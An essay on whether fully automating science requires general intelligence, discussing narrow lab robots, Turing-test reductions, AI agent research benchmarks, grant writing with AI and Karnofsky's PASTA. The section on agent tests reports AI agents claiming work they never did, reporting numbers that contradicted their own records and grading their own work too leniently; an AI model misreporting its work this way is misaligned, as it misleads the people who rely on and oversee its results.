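Adam showed that a narrow system can do some research, but it doesn't follow that narrow systems could do all of it. That claim could mean that one narrow system could do the research in every field, which is close to a contradiction. It could also mean that for each field, somebody could build a narrow system to do its research. People who doubt that science is AI-complete need only the second claim, but they have to explain who would build all those systems.

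### A machine for every field

*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024), a survey that King co-wrote, describes three more systems. A-Lab makes inorganic powders. WormBot-AI can test thousands of treatments a year for their effect on the lifespan of worms. AutoRA designs online psychology experiments, collects the answers and looks for models that fit them, though it had not yet discovered anything new. All of these systems work within a range of experiments and models that people set.

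Some specialised systems can be adapted to closely related problems. Researchers retrained BacterAI, a system that had learned the metabolism of one species of bacterium, on a second species. It mapped the second species' metabolism more efficiently than it would have from scratch, although the two species differ in what they can metabolise. But two species of bacteria have far more in common than microbiology and archaeology do, so this result doesn't show that such a system could transfer between distant fields.

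If people kept adding specialized machines until every field had one, the collection would still have a gap whenever a new field opened, as molecular biology did in the twentieth century. Discoveries also often come from applying one field's ideas in another, which these machines couldn't do unless at least one of them could work in both fields.

Someone or something has to build the machine for a new field. If people build it, they will repeat the work of Adam's builders, including deciding what counts as a hypothesis and which measurements to trust, so science is not fully automated. If a machine builds it, that machine must be able to learn an unfamiliar subject well enough to make those decisions.

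Eric Drexler proposed something like this in 2019 under the name "comprehensive AI services". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the proposal as many limited services working together, with one modelling the world, another planning and a third deciding, and some able to develop and train others. The collection can be very capable even though no single service is. On the definition of general intelligence used here, which allows for a set of systems, the collection is a general intelligence if its services can produce a new service for any cognitive task. If they can produce only research services, science might be fully automated without general intelligence.

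It is hard to see what would keep the building services within that limit. A service that can set up research in any field must be able to set up research on landlords and tenants, or on how children learn to read. That is not the same as being able to negotiate a lease or teach a child, but it is a good step towards both. The case for narrow systems looks weakest in the sciences of human behaviour.

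### A reduction through the science of behaviour

The idea of asking an automated scientist how a person would reply to a remark can be worked out in full. Suppose a machine has a complete science of human behaviour, so that, given a person and a situation, it can calculate how likely the person is to do each thing she might do next. One could then use it to take the Turing test:

1. Describe an experiment in which a volunteer of a certain age and background sits at a keyboard and reads the judge's message.
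2. Ask the machine how likely she is to type each possible reply.
3. Pick a reply at random according to those probabilities and send it.
4. When the judge writes back, add the exchange to the description and repeat.

If the probabilities are right, the conversation follows the same distribution as one with a real volunteer, so the judge can only guess. If the judge asks for a proof or a legal brief, the description can be of a mathematician or a lawyer who has a month to work on it. Writing the description is quick, as Yampolskiy's definition requires, so every problem that humans can solve would reduce to the science of behaviour.

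The machine need not be perfect. Suppose its probability for any set of possible replies is within ε of the true probability at each turn. Over n replies, the errors add up to at most nε, so a judge who is equally likely to face a human or the machine will correctly identify which one it is with probability at most 1/2 + nε/2. If ε is 1% and there are twenty replies, the judge will be right at most 60% of the time.

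The weak point is that no actual science of behaviour is like this. Psychologists mostly predict averages, and not very precisely. They might find that 70% of people prefer a sure £30 to a gamble, but this doesn't tell anyone what a particular woman would say about the last film she saw. A thousand people's replies also can't be averaged into one reply to send to the judge. The reduction therefore holds only for a *finished* science of behaviour, which would be at least as hard as an AI-complete problem.

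A finished science of behaviour may also be impossible. Musslick and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that discovery in cognitive science may be computationally intractable even with unlimited data. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram gives a more general reason, which is that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to work through every step. This limits humans and machines alike, so he concludes that no AI will ever completely "solve science". If conversation is such a process, a scientist could know every law of the brain and still be unable to predict a reply without simulating the whole person. The simulated person could discuss films, but the general intelligence would then come from the simulation.

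Models trained to predict behaviour offer a rough check on how far the reduction gets in practice. Binz and colleagues made one such model, Centaur, by further training a general language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) reports that the model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did, and that it carried over to entirely new domains.

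Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about this proposal, which treats a match in behaviour as a sign that the model works like a mind. The reduction doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it needs only correct predictions. But an experiment allows far fewer possible responses than free conversation, so Centaur's success is little evidence of the error per reply. Its builders also worked in the opposite direction from the reduction, turning a model that could already converse into a predictor of behaviour, so Centaur cannot show that a science of behaviour would produce conversation.

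### What makes a scientific task hard to automate

Musslick and colleagues name four factors that limit automation. The first is the availability and quality of the inputs. To find a research question, a scientist may draw on the opinions of peers, news articles and funding announcements, which are often unreliable and rarely come in a form a machine can easily use. The second is computational complexity, since the number of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of variables. The third is hardware. Recording from inside a brain takes very advanced robotics, and laboratory equipment tends to suit only one field, so materials scientists have been able to adapt relatively little from drug discovery, which is more heavily automated. The fourth is the subjectivity of the goal. For example, two models may both explain the data, and the choice between them is partly a matter of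 taste.

These factors can offset one another. Programs that look for equations in data had to search enormous numbers of candidates until large, cheap datasets made possible methods that need less computation.

Only some of these obstacles bear on general intelligence. People can't complete an exponentially large search either, and they get by with experiments that are good enough. Hardware is largely a matter of money and engineering, and even a brilliant machine could not record from a brain without suitable instruments. Hardware may delay automated science, which matters for the timing claim, but it has little to do with whether general intelligence is necessary. Messy inputs and vague goals are more relevant, because coping with them is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Adam's builders had removed both before the robot started. Language models have made messy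 inputs much less of an obstacle, since they can read articles, announcements and code in almost any format. Vague goals remain an obstacle, above all in choosing questions.

### Choosing the questions

Musslick and colleagues argue that identifying a research question means considering what society needs and what interests the scientific community. Both change with human circumstances, so one can argue that people should always take part in the choice. They write that fully automating this step "might not only be impractical but also undesirable".

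An objection to letting machines choose research questions supports AI-completeness only if it claims that machines cannot choose well. People might insist on deciding for themselves whether to study a rare childhood disease or common back pain, even if a machine could predict exactly what they would decide after long reflection. Chess federations similarly ban computers from human tournaments, though not because computers play badly. People's wish to decide would be a good reason to leave the choice to them, but it would not show that making the choice takes general intelligence.

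Researchers at Harvard distinguish the "easy problem" of science, solving a problem that someone has already formulated, from the "hard problem" of finding the problem, according to TechTalks' *Can AI make scientific discoveries?*. They say present systems "will never automatically generate or choose to investigate new scientific problems". In their historical examples, scientists changed the question as they worked, whereas the programs searched a space of possibilities that people had fixed.

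An AI agent has already chosen its own research questions, so "never" is wrong if taken literally. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent detailed instructions for finding a question, asked only that it concern societal problems that open data could help to study, and reported all five consecutive runs. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions in total, and in each run it chose one and produced a paper with no research advice from people. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard, but no human reviewer assessed them.

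In one development run, the instructions set the field as computer science, and 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicated data, topics that resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run itself. When Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned societal problems. He also changed other instructions between runs, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the agent's judgment of which questions matter seems to have come largely from a sentence or two that a person had written.

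In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models choose research questions as scientists do. They gave models the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. Their score for ideas counts matches on five features of each paper, including its problem, approach and research plan, and gives rarer matches more weight. Human papers scored only about 11% to 14% when compared with one another, so Zhong and colleagues used that as the human level. The models averaged 18% of that level. They often found the same problems as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches.

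A machine might disagree with human researchers because it has found a better question. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing which came from machines. The machine proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that people had missed. But the six models included light ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may choose better questions.

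Taste in research ideas is hard to specify, even for people who have it. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that Krenn's group collected more than 4,000 ratings of machine-generated ideas from over a hundred research group leaders and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. This doesn't prove that machines can't learn taste. Musslick and colleagues, replying to a similar worry, point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that language models write fluently although nobody fully understands how they do it.

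Krenn and Champion also describe a very simple form of curiosity, in which programs earned a reward for taking actions whose consequences they could not yet predict. These programs learned to play many computer games without using the score. Choosing what to look at next within a given world therefore does not require general intelligence, and Eve did something similar with uncertain compounds. But nobody has shown that such a simple rule can solve the different problem of choosing which world to look at.

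### Tests on open problems

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research questions chosen for them. In its "shadow evaluation", an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper without seeing the original. Researchers who wrote the original then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

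They used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other called for a way to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, graphics processors and web access.

The agents did all the engineering alone. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and, in one case, found out why four rented machines kept crashing. People intervened only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable paper. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

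The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and drawn conclusions that the results did not support. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

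The agents started well, with hypotheses much like those the authors had first tried, but went wrong when the hypotheses failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over. When their own AI reviewer kept recommending rejection, they added caveats. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent. A rerun of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, though that agent spent all its credit in about two days.

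Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. But they released the reviews and much of the other material, and the faults they describe are hard to attribute to the graders' taste.

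*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with newer models. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and specified what a good follow-up must achieve. All the work could be done on a computer. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. In 114 of them, the automated judge found breaches of research integrity, such as claims of work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

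The zero makes the results look worse than they were, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. 128 papers lacked a required file or record, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. If meeting 90% of the scientists' conditions for success had been enough, Astra would have passed on 4 of its 15 papers. However, Astra was grading its own work.

When Lee and colleagues inspected 64 of the runs, they found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 and had pressed on when they should have gone back in 34. Going back was easy for the robot that rediscovered known yeast chemistry in 2004, because it had a list of hypotheses and crossed off the ones that experiments refuted. An agent with an open question has no such list, so it must notice when its whole approach is wrong and think of another. Detectives and plumbers need this ability too. The agents lacked it,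 rather than knowledge of a particular field, which gives some support to the view that open-ended research takes general intelligence.

### Necessity, or the route taken

The agents in all these tests run on general language models, and so does Sakana's AI Scientist. This doesn't show that research across many fields requires a general system, because developers had other reasons to use language models, which already existed, could already write code and cost little to adapt.

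Centaur, a general language model with extra training, provides better evidence because it can be compared with narrow models. It predicted people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for that purpose, which suggests that breadth helps. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that it also predicted them better than the same language model without the extra training, so specialisation helped too. Neither comparison shows that breadth is necessary.

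The agents' failures don't establish the necessity claim, whether or not today's language models count as generally intelligent. If the models do count, then general intelligence is not enough for open-ended research, and the equivalence claim fails, at least by that standard of general intelligence. If they don't, then systems without general intelligence can already do much of the engineering work of research in several fields, and it remains open whether such systems will be able to do the rest.

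A direct test would be to train a model on the scientific literature, code and data of every field, and on as little else as possible. If it did research as well as a general model of the same size, that would suggest general training is convenient for automating science but not necessary. If it did worse mainly in anthropology and psychology, that would suggest general knowledge matters much more for studying people than for natural science. If it did worse in physics as well, the claim that research requires general intelligence would look much stronger.

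## Does the claim become trivial when science includes grants, mentoring, management and public communication?

American professors expect to spend only a little over a third of their working time on research. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, emailed 130,785 professors at the 158 US universities with the largest research budgets, and 4,357 completed the survey. On average they expected to work 49 hours a week over the next five years:

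| Activity | Share of working time | Hours a week, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 37% | 18 |
| Teaching and advising outside their own research | 27% | 13 |
| Administration | 16% | 8 |
| Raising money for research | 9% | 4 |
| Clinical work | 4% | 2 |
| Other | 7% | 3 |

The response rate of 3.33% is low, but respondents had grant and publication records much like everyone else's. Medical professors answered less often than the rest.

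Surveys of how academics spend their time differ on whether mentoring counts as research. Myers and colleagues count supervising a doctoral student's project as research, while Iowa State University counts it as instruction. Iowa State's tenured and tenure-track staff logged their hours in autumn 2018, and Inside Iowa State's *Report shows how a faculty work week is spent* (2019) gives an average week of 54.8 hours. Research and creative work took 21.6 of those hours and instruction took 22.1, including 8.8 hours of mentoring student research, advising and developing courses.

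Part of the time counted as research goes on paperwork. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal agencies, asked 23,325 academics with federal grants about their administrative work, and 6,081 replied. Rockwell (2009) reports in *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* that the average lead investigator spent 42% of their time on a federal project on administration. (This is a share of the project's hours, so it isn't comparable with the 16% in the table, which is a share of the whole week.) The partnership repeated the survey in 2012 and received replies from 13,453 investigators at 111 institutions (Loma Linda University, 2015). Huron (2016), a consultancy, says the result was the same.

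The best figures on grant proposals come from a small 2012 survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in the United States, reported in *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015). An average proposal took its lead investigator 116 hours and the co-investigators 55 hours between them. Investigators who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding. About one proposal in five succeeded at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and slightly more at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. At a one-in-five success rate, scientists spent about 855 hours on proposals for every grant awarded. Respondents agreed mildly that writing proposals had benefits apart from the money. They agreed more strongly that it improved their scientific thinking than that it helped them train students.

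O\*NET, the US database of occupations, lists fourteen tasks for *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists*. Preparing tissue samples is research by any definition. Teaching physicians, applying for grants, advising educators and conferring with health departments are closer to what the university department head meant when he said that science is the whole profession. Mentoring appears only in a longer list of general activities, as "Coaching and Developing Others", along with building teams and scheduling other people's work. Of the medical scientists who answered O\*NET's questions, 84% had face-to-face discussions every day and 78% were in constant contact with others.

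### The mentor and the judge

Any duty that obliges a scientist to respond to whatever another person says can carry a Turing test. A doctoral student may come to her mentor with a failed experiment, a visa problem, a proof she can't follow or a film that has made her doubt her choice of career. Suppose a machine can mentor, in the sense that it replies to anything a student says as well as the best human mentor would. The judge in a Turing test could then use it like this:

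1. The judge types a message, and an assistant passes it to the machine as the student's opening remark.
2. The machine replies as a mentor would, and the assistant passes the reply to the judge.
3. The judge writes back, and the conversation continues, with the machine remembering what the student has said.

The assistant only copies text, so the rewriting is fast enough for Yampolskiy's definition. Any other problem that people can solve in writing can be rewritten the same way, because the judge can say she needs the answer for her thesis. Humans can also mentor, so mentoring meets both of his conditions and is AI-complete.

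The reduction works only if a mentor has to answer anything a student asks, just as the Turing test is AI-complete only if the judge may ask anything. A good mentor may tell a student that he is no lawyer and that she should see the legal aid office. A spokesperson can decline even more, since "I can't comment on that" is an acceptable answer to a journalist. A machine that discussed the thesis and declined the rest could do much of a mentor's job, and the judge would never get a legal brief out of it. It would still need to know what to decline, which can be hard. For example, a student who says that the experiment failed because she has stopped sleeping is not really asking about the experiment. But recognising a question one can't answer takes less ability than answering it.

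Managing a laboratory resembles mentoring, because a manager deciding which colleague gets the microscope must listen to whatever reasons the colleagues offer. A grant writer instead uses a funder's call and a research plan to produce a document about that research, so the judge has no natural way to ask about an unrelated subject such as a film. Of the duties the department head adds to science, the open-ended dealings with people therefore make his version AI-complete, and grant writing adds little.

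A job is at least as hard to automate as any of its parts, because a machine that does the whole job can do each part. So if mentoring is AI-complete and counts as part of science, fully automating science is at least as hard, whatever research requires. The same argument would apply to a professor who only mentored. If science meant only research, the argument would no longer apply, and we would have to answer the harder question of whether research in every field takes general intelligence.

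The head of a school has to deal with whatever a parent, pupil or inspector brings up, so running a school is AI-complete by the same argument. So is running a hotel, a parish or a family doctor's practice. Being AI-complete in this sense therefore doesn't make science special.

If science includes grants, mentoring, management and public communication, the claim that it is AI-complete is true or very nearly true, but we learn nothing about science in particular from it. The claim is still useful for judging companies, because one that promises a machine to replace scientists in everything they do has promised general intelligence, and people can hold it to that. But a claim that depends on tasks such as mentoring can't be applied to laboratory work alone. For example, it doesn't follow that machines must be able to do everything before one can find a malaria drug. The robot Eve screened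 compounds against malaria enzymes without having to mentor students.

### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

A better argument for a similar conclusion starts from the jobs that researchers actually have. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make it in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They argue against the popular view that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else".

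Erdil and Barnett took O\*NET's fourteen tasks for medical scientists and marked those that they thought a system could do by abstract reasoning alone. By this they meant purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including writing reports, coding and proving theorems. They marked six. The table below groups the tasks by kind of work and gives O\*NET's importance scores as they reported them:

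| Kind of work | Tasks and importance scores | Doable by abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Handling materials and instruments | Following safety procedures (92), preparing and analysing samples (87), using laboratory equipment (70) | None |
| Investigating | Evaluating the effects of drugs and parasites (91), planning and directing studies (87), developing methods and instruments (78), studying physiology (77), tracing the causes of disease (73) | None |
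| Setting standards and publishing | Standardising doses and manufacturing procedures (82), writing articles (75) | Both |
| Dealing with students, funders and officials | Teaching (78), writing grant applications (75), conferring on health standards (67), advising physicians and educators (60) | All |

The six tasks they marked have an average importance of 73, compared with 82 for the other eight. The six included only one of the five most important tasks, standardising doses, which O\*NET OnLine now lists ninth.

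To see whether medical scientists were unusual, Erdil and Barnett had GPT-4.5 label the tasks of twelve common research occupations as needing only abstract reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. As with medical scientists, much of the work required physical handling or the ability to act independently over long periods. Erdil and Barnett concluded that a system able to do the whole job would need to operate ordinary computer programs, coordinate with human teams, keep a complicated project going for a long time and handle physical objects. They argue that by the time a system could do all that, AI would probably already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

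This is a version of the necessity claim, and unlike the argument from mentoring, it concerns research. A machine with those four abilities would be useful almost anywhere. A company might work hard to automate research early because research is so valuable, but the extra effort would not reduce the number of abilities the whole job requires.

The labels are the weak part. Erdil and Barnett call their labels guesses, and report no second opinion from medical scientists and no test of any system on the tasks. For the twelve occupations, they published their conversation with GPT-4.5, so anyone can check the method. But those labels are still a language model's estimates, based on brief task descriptions, of what language models can do.

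Some individual labels are also doubtful. Teaching laboratory procedures counts as abstract reasoning, although it includes physically showing new technicians how to hold a pipette. Planning and directing studies doesn't count, although much of the planning happens at a desk. Conferring with health departments is classed as easy, yet coordinating with human teams is among the abilities supposed to make research hard.

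The table leaves out mentoring because O\*NET doesn't list it as a separate task. The closest task it includes is teaching the principles of medicine, but explaining those principles is much easier than mentoring work such as persuading a student not to quit.

Even allowing for errors, the pattern counts against the view that a scientist's other duties are what make science hard to automate. Teaching, grant writing and advising are all among the easier tasks to automate, while all the bench work is among the harder ones. If Erdil and Barnett are roughly right, counting the profession's other duties as part of science mostly adds work that language models could take over first.

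I don't think this contradicts the argument from mentoring, where all the difficulty was in conversation, because a task that takes "abstract reasoning alone" can still require general intelligence. A typed Turing test needs only linguistic, logical and mathematical abilities, so a task can be on the easy side of the table and still be AI-complete. But the reduction needs a machine that can deal with any person and any question, and a machine that teaches anatomy fairly well may arrive long before that.

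By contrast, bench work is hard for machines partly because it needs hands, and a general intelligence without a body could not slice a tissue sample. Like other hardware obstacles, this is a better reason to expect delays than to think that science requires general intelligence. The need to keep a long project on course better supports Erdil and Barnett's conclusion. The AI agents whose conference papers researchers rejected in 2026 had done all their own engineering but failed to keep their projects on course.

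Their argument is also based on the job as people do it now. The most important task on the list is following safety procedures with toxic materials, and people need many of those procedures because they can inhale the materials. Science without human scientists might not need all these duties, so a machine might eliminate some of them without learning to do them.

### Grant writing after ChatGPT

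Grant writing is the best case for checking these guesses, because scientists have used AI for it since late 2022 and funders keep records. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and short phrases that language models overuse appeared in the abstracts of 221,425 grants that NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) funded between late 2017 and mid-2026. After the release of ChatGPT, these expressions became more common in abstracts from all three funders, by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UKRI. The abstracts did not get longer, and their sentences stayed about the same length.

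Some people wrote like ChatGPT before it existed, so the style of a single abstract can't prove that AI helped write it. Naser measured the share of recent abstracts that used these expressions at a rate that was rare before ChatGPT, then subtracted the share expected from human style alone. The excess suggests that between 4% and 8% of funded NSF abstracts had substantial AI help, depending on the cut-off, with lower figures at the other two funders. Naser treats this as a minimum, assuming that people's own style would not have changed anyway.

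Expressions associated with AI writing have recently become rarer at NSF and UKRI, but not at NIH. Researchers may be using AI less, newer models may produce these expressions less often, or applicants may have learned to delete them. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so they are a poor basis for policing AI use.

Data on funded grants also leave out the proposals that failed. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used confidential data on all the proposals that two large American universities sent to NSF and NIH for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, as well as every public award from those years. They estimated the share of sentences in each abstract that a language model had modified. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no modified sentences and the other with around 10%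 to 15%.

Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding than those with low use. At NSF, they detected no difference. Proposals with higher AI use also described less distinctive projects, closer to what the agency had funded the year before. To check whether wording alone explained this, they had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the abstracts' distinctiveness barely changed.

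The studies stress that these are correlations. Scientists may use AI more for safe proposals and write the daring ones without it. AI's help did no visible harm to applicants' chances, which fits the guess that grant writing is relatively easy for AI. But nobody in these studies handed over the whole task, and most of the text was probably still human.

Some investigators seem to have come close to automating grant writing. NIH (2025) announced that AI tools had enabled lead investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. At 116 hours per proposal (von Hippel and von Hippel), 40 proposals would take 4,640 hours, or nearly two years of 49-hour weeks. Nobody could have written that many for one round without AI, even by recycling a lot of text.

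NIH responded by limiting each lead investigator to six applications a year, starting with the September 2025 deadline. It also said it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold later awards or end the grant. Northeastern University's *NIH Releases March 2026 NIHGPS Revision* (2026) reports that the agency's general grant rules now include a limit on applications and guidelines on AI. The limit affects very few people, as NIH admitted that few investigators had been sending more than six applications a year. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) gives fairness and the strain on reviewers as the agency's reasons.

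In Europe, AI is harder to separate from other causes. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, 60% more than the year before. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that the planned budget would fund about 373 of them, or one in twenty. But the ERC had also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after the doctorate to 0–10 years. Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has served on an ERC panel, thinks AI was a major factor. She judged a large share of what she read to be AI-generated because it was dull, poor and unoriginal. People can write dull proposals too, so her impression is weak evidence of how many were AI-generated.

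European Research Council (ERC) panels that once discussed 50 to 150 proposals in a week now face more than 250, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. In April 2026 the council's president, Maria Leptin, proposed making unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against this, and within a fortnight she withdrew the proposal for everything except Synergy Grants, which go to small groups working on one problem.

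British funders have considered using AI in their own work. From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight measures, including limits on demand where it expects many applications, interviews for riskier awards, and a trial in which staff reject weak applications before review. It will also have an AI assess past applications and compare its conclusions with people's decisions.

One UKRI-funded competition, a call for cybersecurity research, had already gone further. An AI rejected half of the applications before any human read them, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September. After protests, CRANE, which handled the applications, agreed to reassess them all, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

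One objection to counting machine-written proposals as automation is that the surge in applications made the system work worse. Writing a proposal used to take a scientist weeks, which kept the numbers down. Now that it is quick, funders get more proposals for the same money and have to limit them another way, as NIH does by capping how many each investigator can submit. A machine can get very good at writing proposals without getting any more science funded, because the number of grants depends on the budget. A better machine would make a difference only if the task were winning grants, and then only at the expense of applicants who didn't have one.

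### Work that only a person may do

NIH's rule about original ideas requires a person to be the source of those ideas, however well AI writes. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lead investigators must certify that each application is "my own original ideas and is not substantially developed by AI", according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Thesify, a company that sells writing software, reports that NIH also prohibits its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

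Scientific publishing and patent law have similar rules. Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot take responsibility for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Stephen Thaler applied for patents naming his AI system as the inventor, but a US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled against him because the law requires an inventor to be a person.

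If being an author, an inventor or an accountable investigator is part of science, then no machine can fully automate science under these rules, however intelligent it is. The equivalence claim then fails for a reason unrelated to Adam. General intelligence would not be enough for science, because a machine could match the best human scientist at everything and still not be allowed to be named as an author. The necessity claim would be trivially true, because no machine could fully automate science, with or without general intelligence.

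It seems better to leave roles that require an accountable person out of the definition. In the 2000s, Adam's software could already have printed the statement that UCSF's investigators have to certify, but the certification has value only because the person making it can lose a grant or a job. This requirement depends on the signer's legal status, so it doesn't help determine how intelligent a system must be. If legislators allowed machines to be inventors and journals accepted them as authors, science would become easier to automate fully even if no machine had improved.

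Accountability does involve some work, though, because a person who signs a paper is supposed to be able to say whether it is right, which requires checking it. Someone could sign hundreds of machine-written manuscripts in an afternoon, but readers would learn very little from the signatures. If journals want a human who can answer for each paper, that person has to read and understand it first, so machines could publish no faster than people could check.

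## Which of those activities would science without human scientists still need?

Journals ask a person to sign a paper because readers want someone to be accountable for it. Several of a scientist's other duties also exist mainly because people do the science. The needed-activities reading includes only what scientific progress requires, so it excludes those duties.

### Karnofsky's PASTA

The best-known version of this reading comes from Holden Karnofsky. In 2021 he coined the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". PASTA may be one system or many working together.

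Karnofsky was trying to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought the term "artificial general intelligence" brought unnecessary baggage and that something narrower would be enough. PASTA might be narrower because it can leave out many abilities, such as running a hotel or comforting a child, that a system doesn't need to invent better solar cells.

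He says only that PASTA *might* be narrower, though, and his sketch of how developers could build it includes both narrower and more general versions. In a narrower one, they train separate AIs for separate roles, such as writing papers, criticising blueprints, judging whether an idea is original and managing the other AIs. In another, AIs acquire generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then study science as a student would. An AI that can learn any subject from a textbook can also learn bookkeeping, so this kind of PASTA would probably be close to a general intelligence.

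Some readers found the definition vague, and one commenter noted that it doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be. By the standards of scientists a century ago, machines already do most of science, including calculations, illustrations and simulations, and the commenter thought going from 90% to 99% automation could take years at a familiar rate of growth. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make progress dramatically faster than it has ever been, but conceded that his essays had not tightly proved this. Even if he is right, his reply doesn't help identify which activities belong on the list.

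Another commenter, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, objected to the word "automate", arguing that nobody can automate the growth of knowledge because nobody can predict it. This seems wrong, because automating a procedure requires knowing how to carry it out, which is possible without knowing the result. Chess programmers cannot predict the moves of their own programs, and Adam's builders did not know which yeast genes it would pick out.

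"Needed" is harder to pin down than "automate", because people may need an activity only on account of being people.

### What the four duties are for

One way to sort the duties is to ask what purpose each serves, and whether that purpose would survive if no scientist were human:

| Duty | What it is for | What would lapse | What would remain, perhaps in another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant writing | Showing a funder what a project needs and why it deserves the money | Weeks of persuasive writing | Dividing money, equipment and computing time among projects |
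| Mentoring | Producing the next generation of researchers | Teaching successors, advice on careers and visas | Keeping a variety of approaches, correcting systems that work badly |
| Laboratory management | Sharing people and equipment, keeping work safe and on course | Hiring, settling quarrels, some safety procedures | Scheduling, supplies, repairs, a record of what has failed |
| Public communication | Letting people use, judge and pay for results | Seeking attention for the sake of a career | Informing those who use or regulate the results, and perhaps everyone else |

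Grant proposals exist because funders have money, scientists have ideas, and neither side knows what the other knows. If one organisation ran all the machines, it could read their records directly and wouldn't need proposals. Rival laboratories would still have a reason to make their projects look good, so their machines might keep writing something like proposals. In either case, a person or machine would still have to decide which projects get resources such as microscope time.

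Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, considers such decisions the core of science. He points out that an AI that proposes hypotheses easily does not make climate fieldwork cheaper. It only adds to the hypotheses waiting to be tested, so allocation would matter more in automated science than it does now. He also argues that people must make these decisions, because the choices depend on human values and a machine can't be held accountable for them.

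Whether he is right about that depends on what is being allocated. The robot that rediscovered known yeast chemistry in 2004 could spend its small budget by a rule because all its experiments served the same goal. No such rule can divide money between a malaria drug and a telescope, because the right division depends on how much people care about each. As with research questions, people might insist on deciding even if a machine could predict their choice. In that case, people would make a few broad decisions, and machines could make the thousands of small ones that follow.

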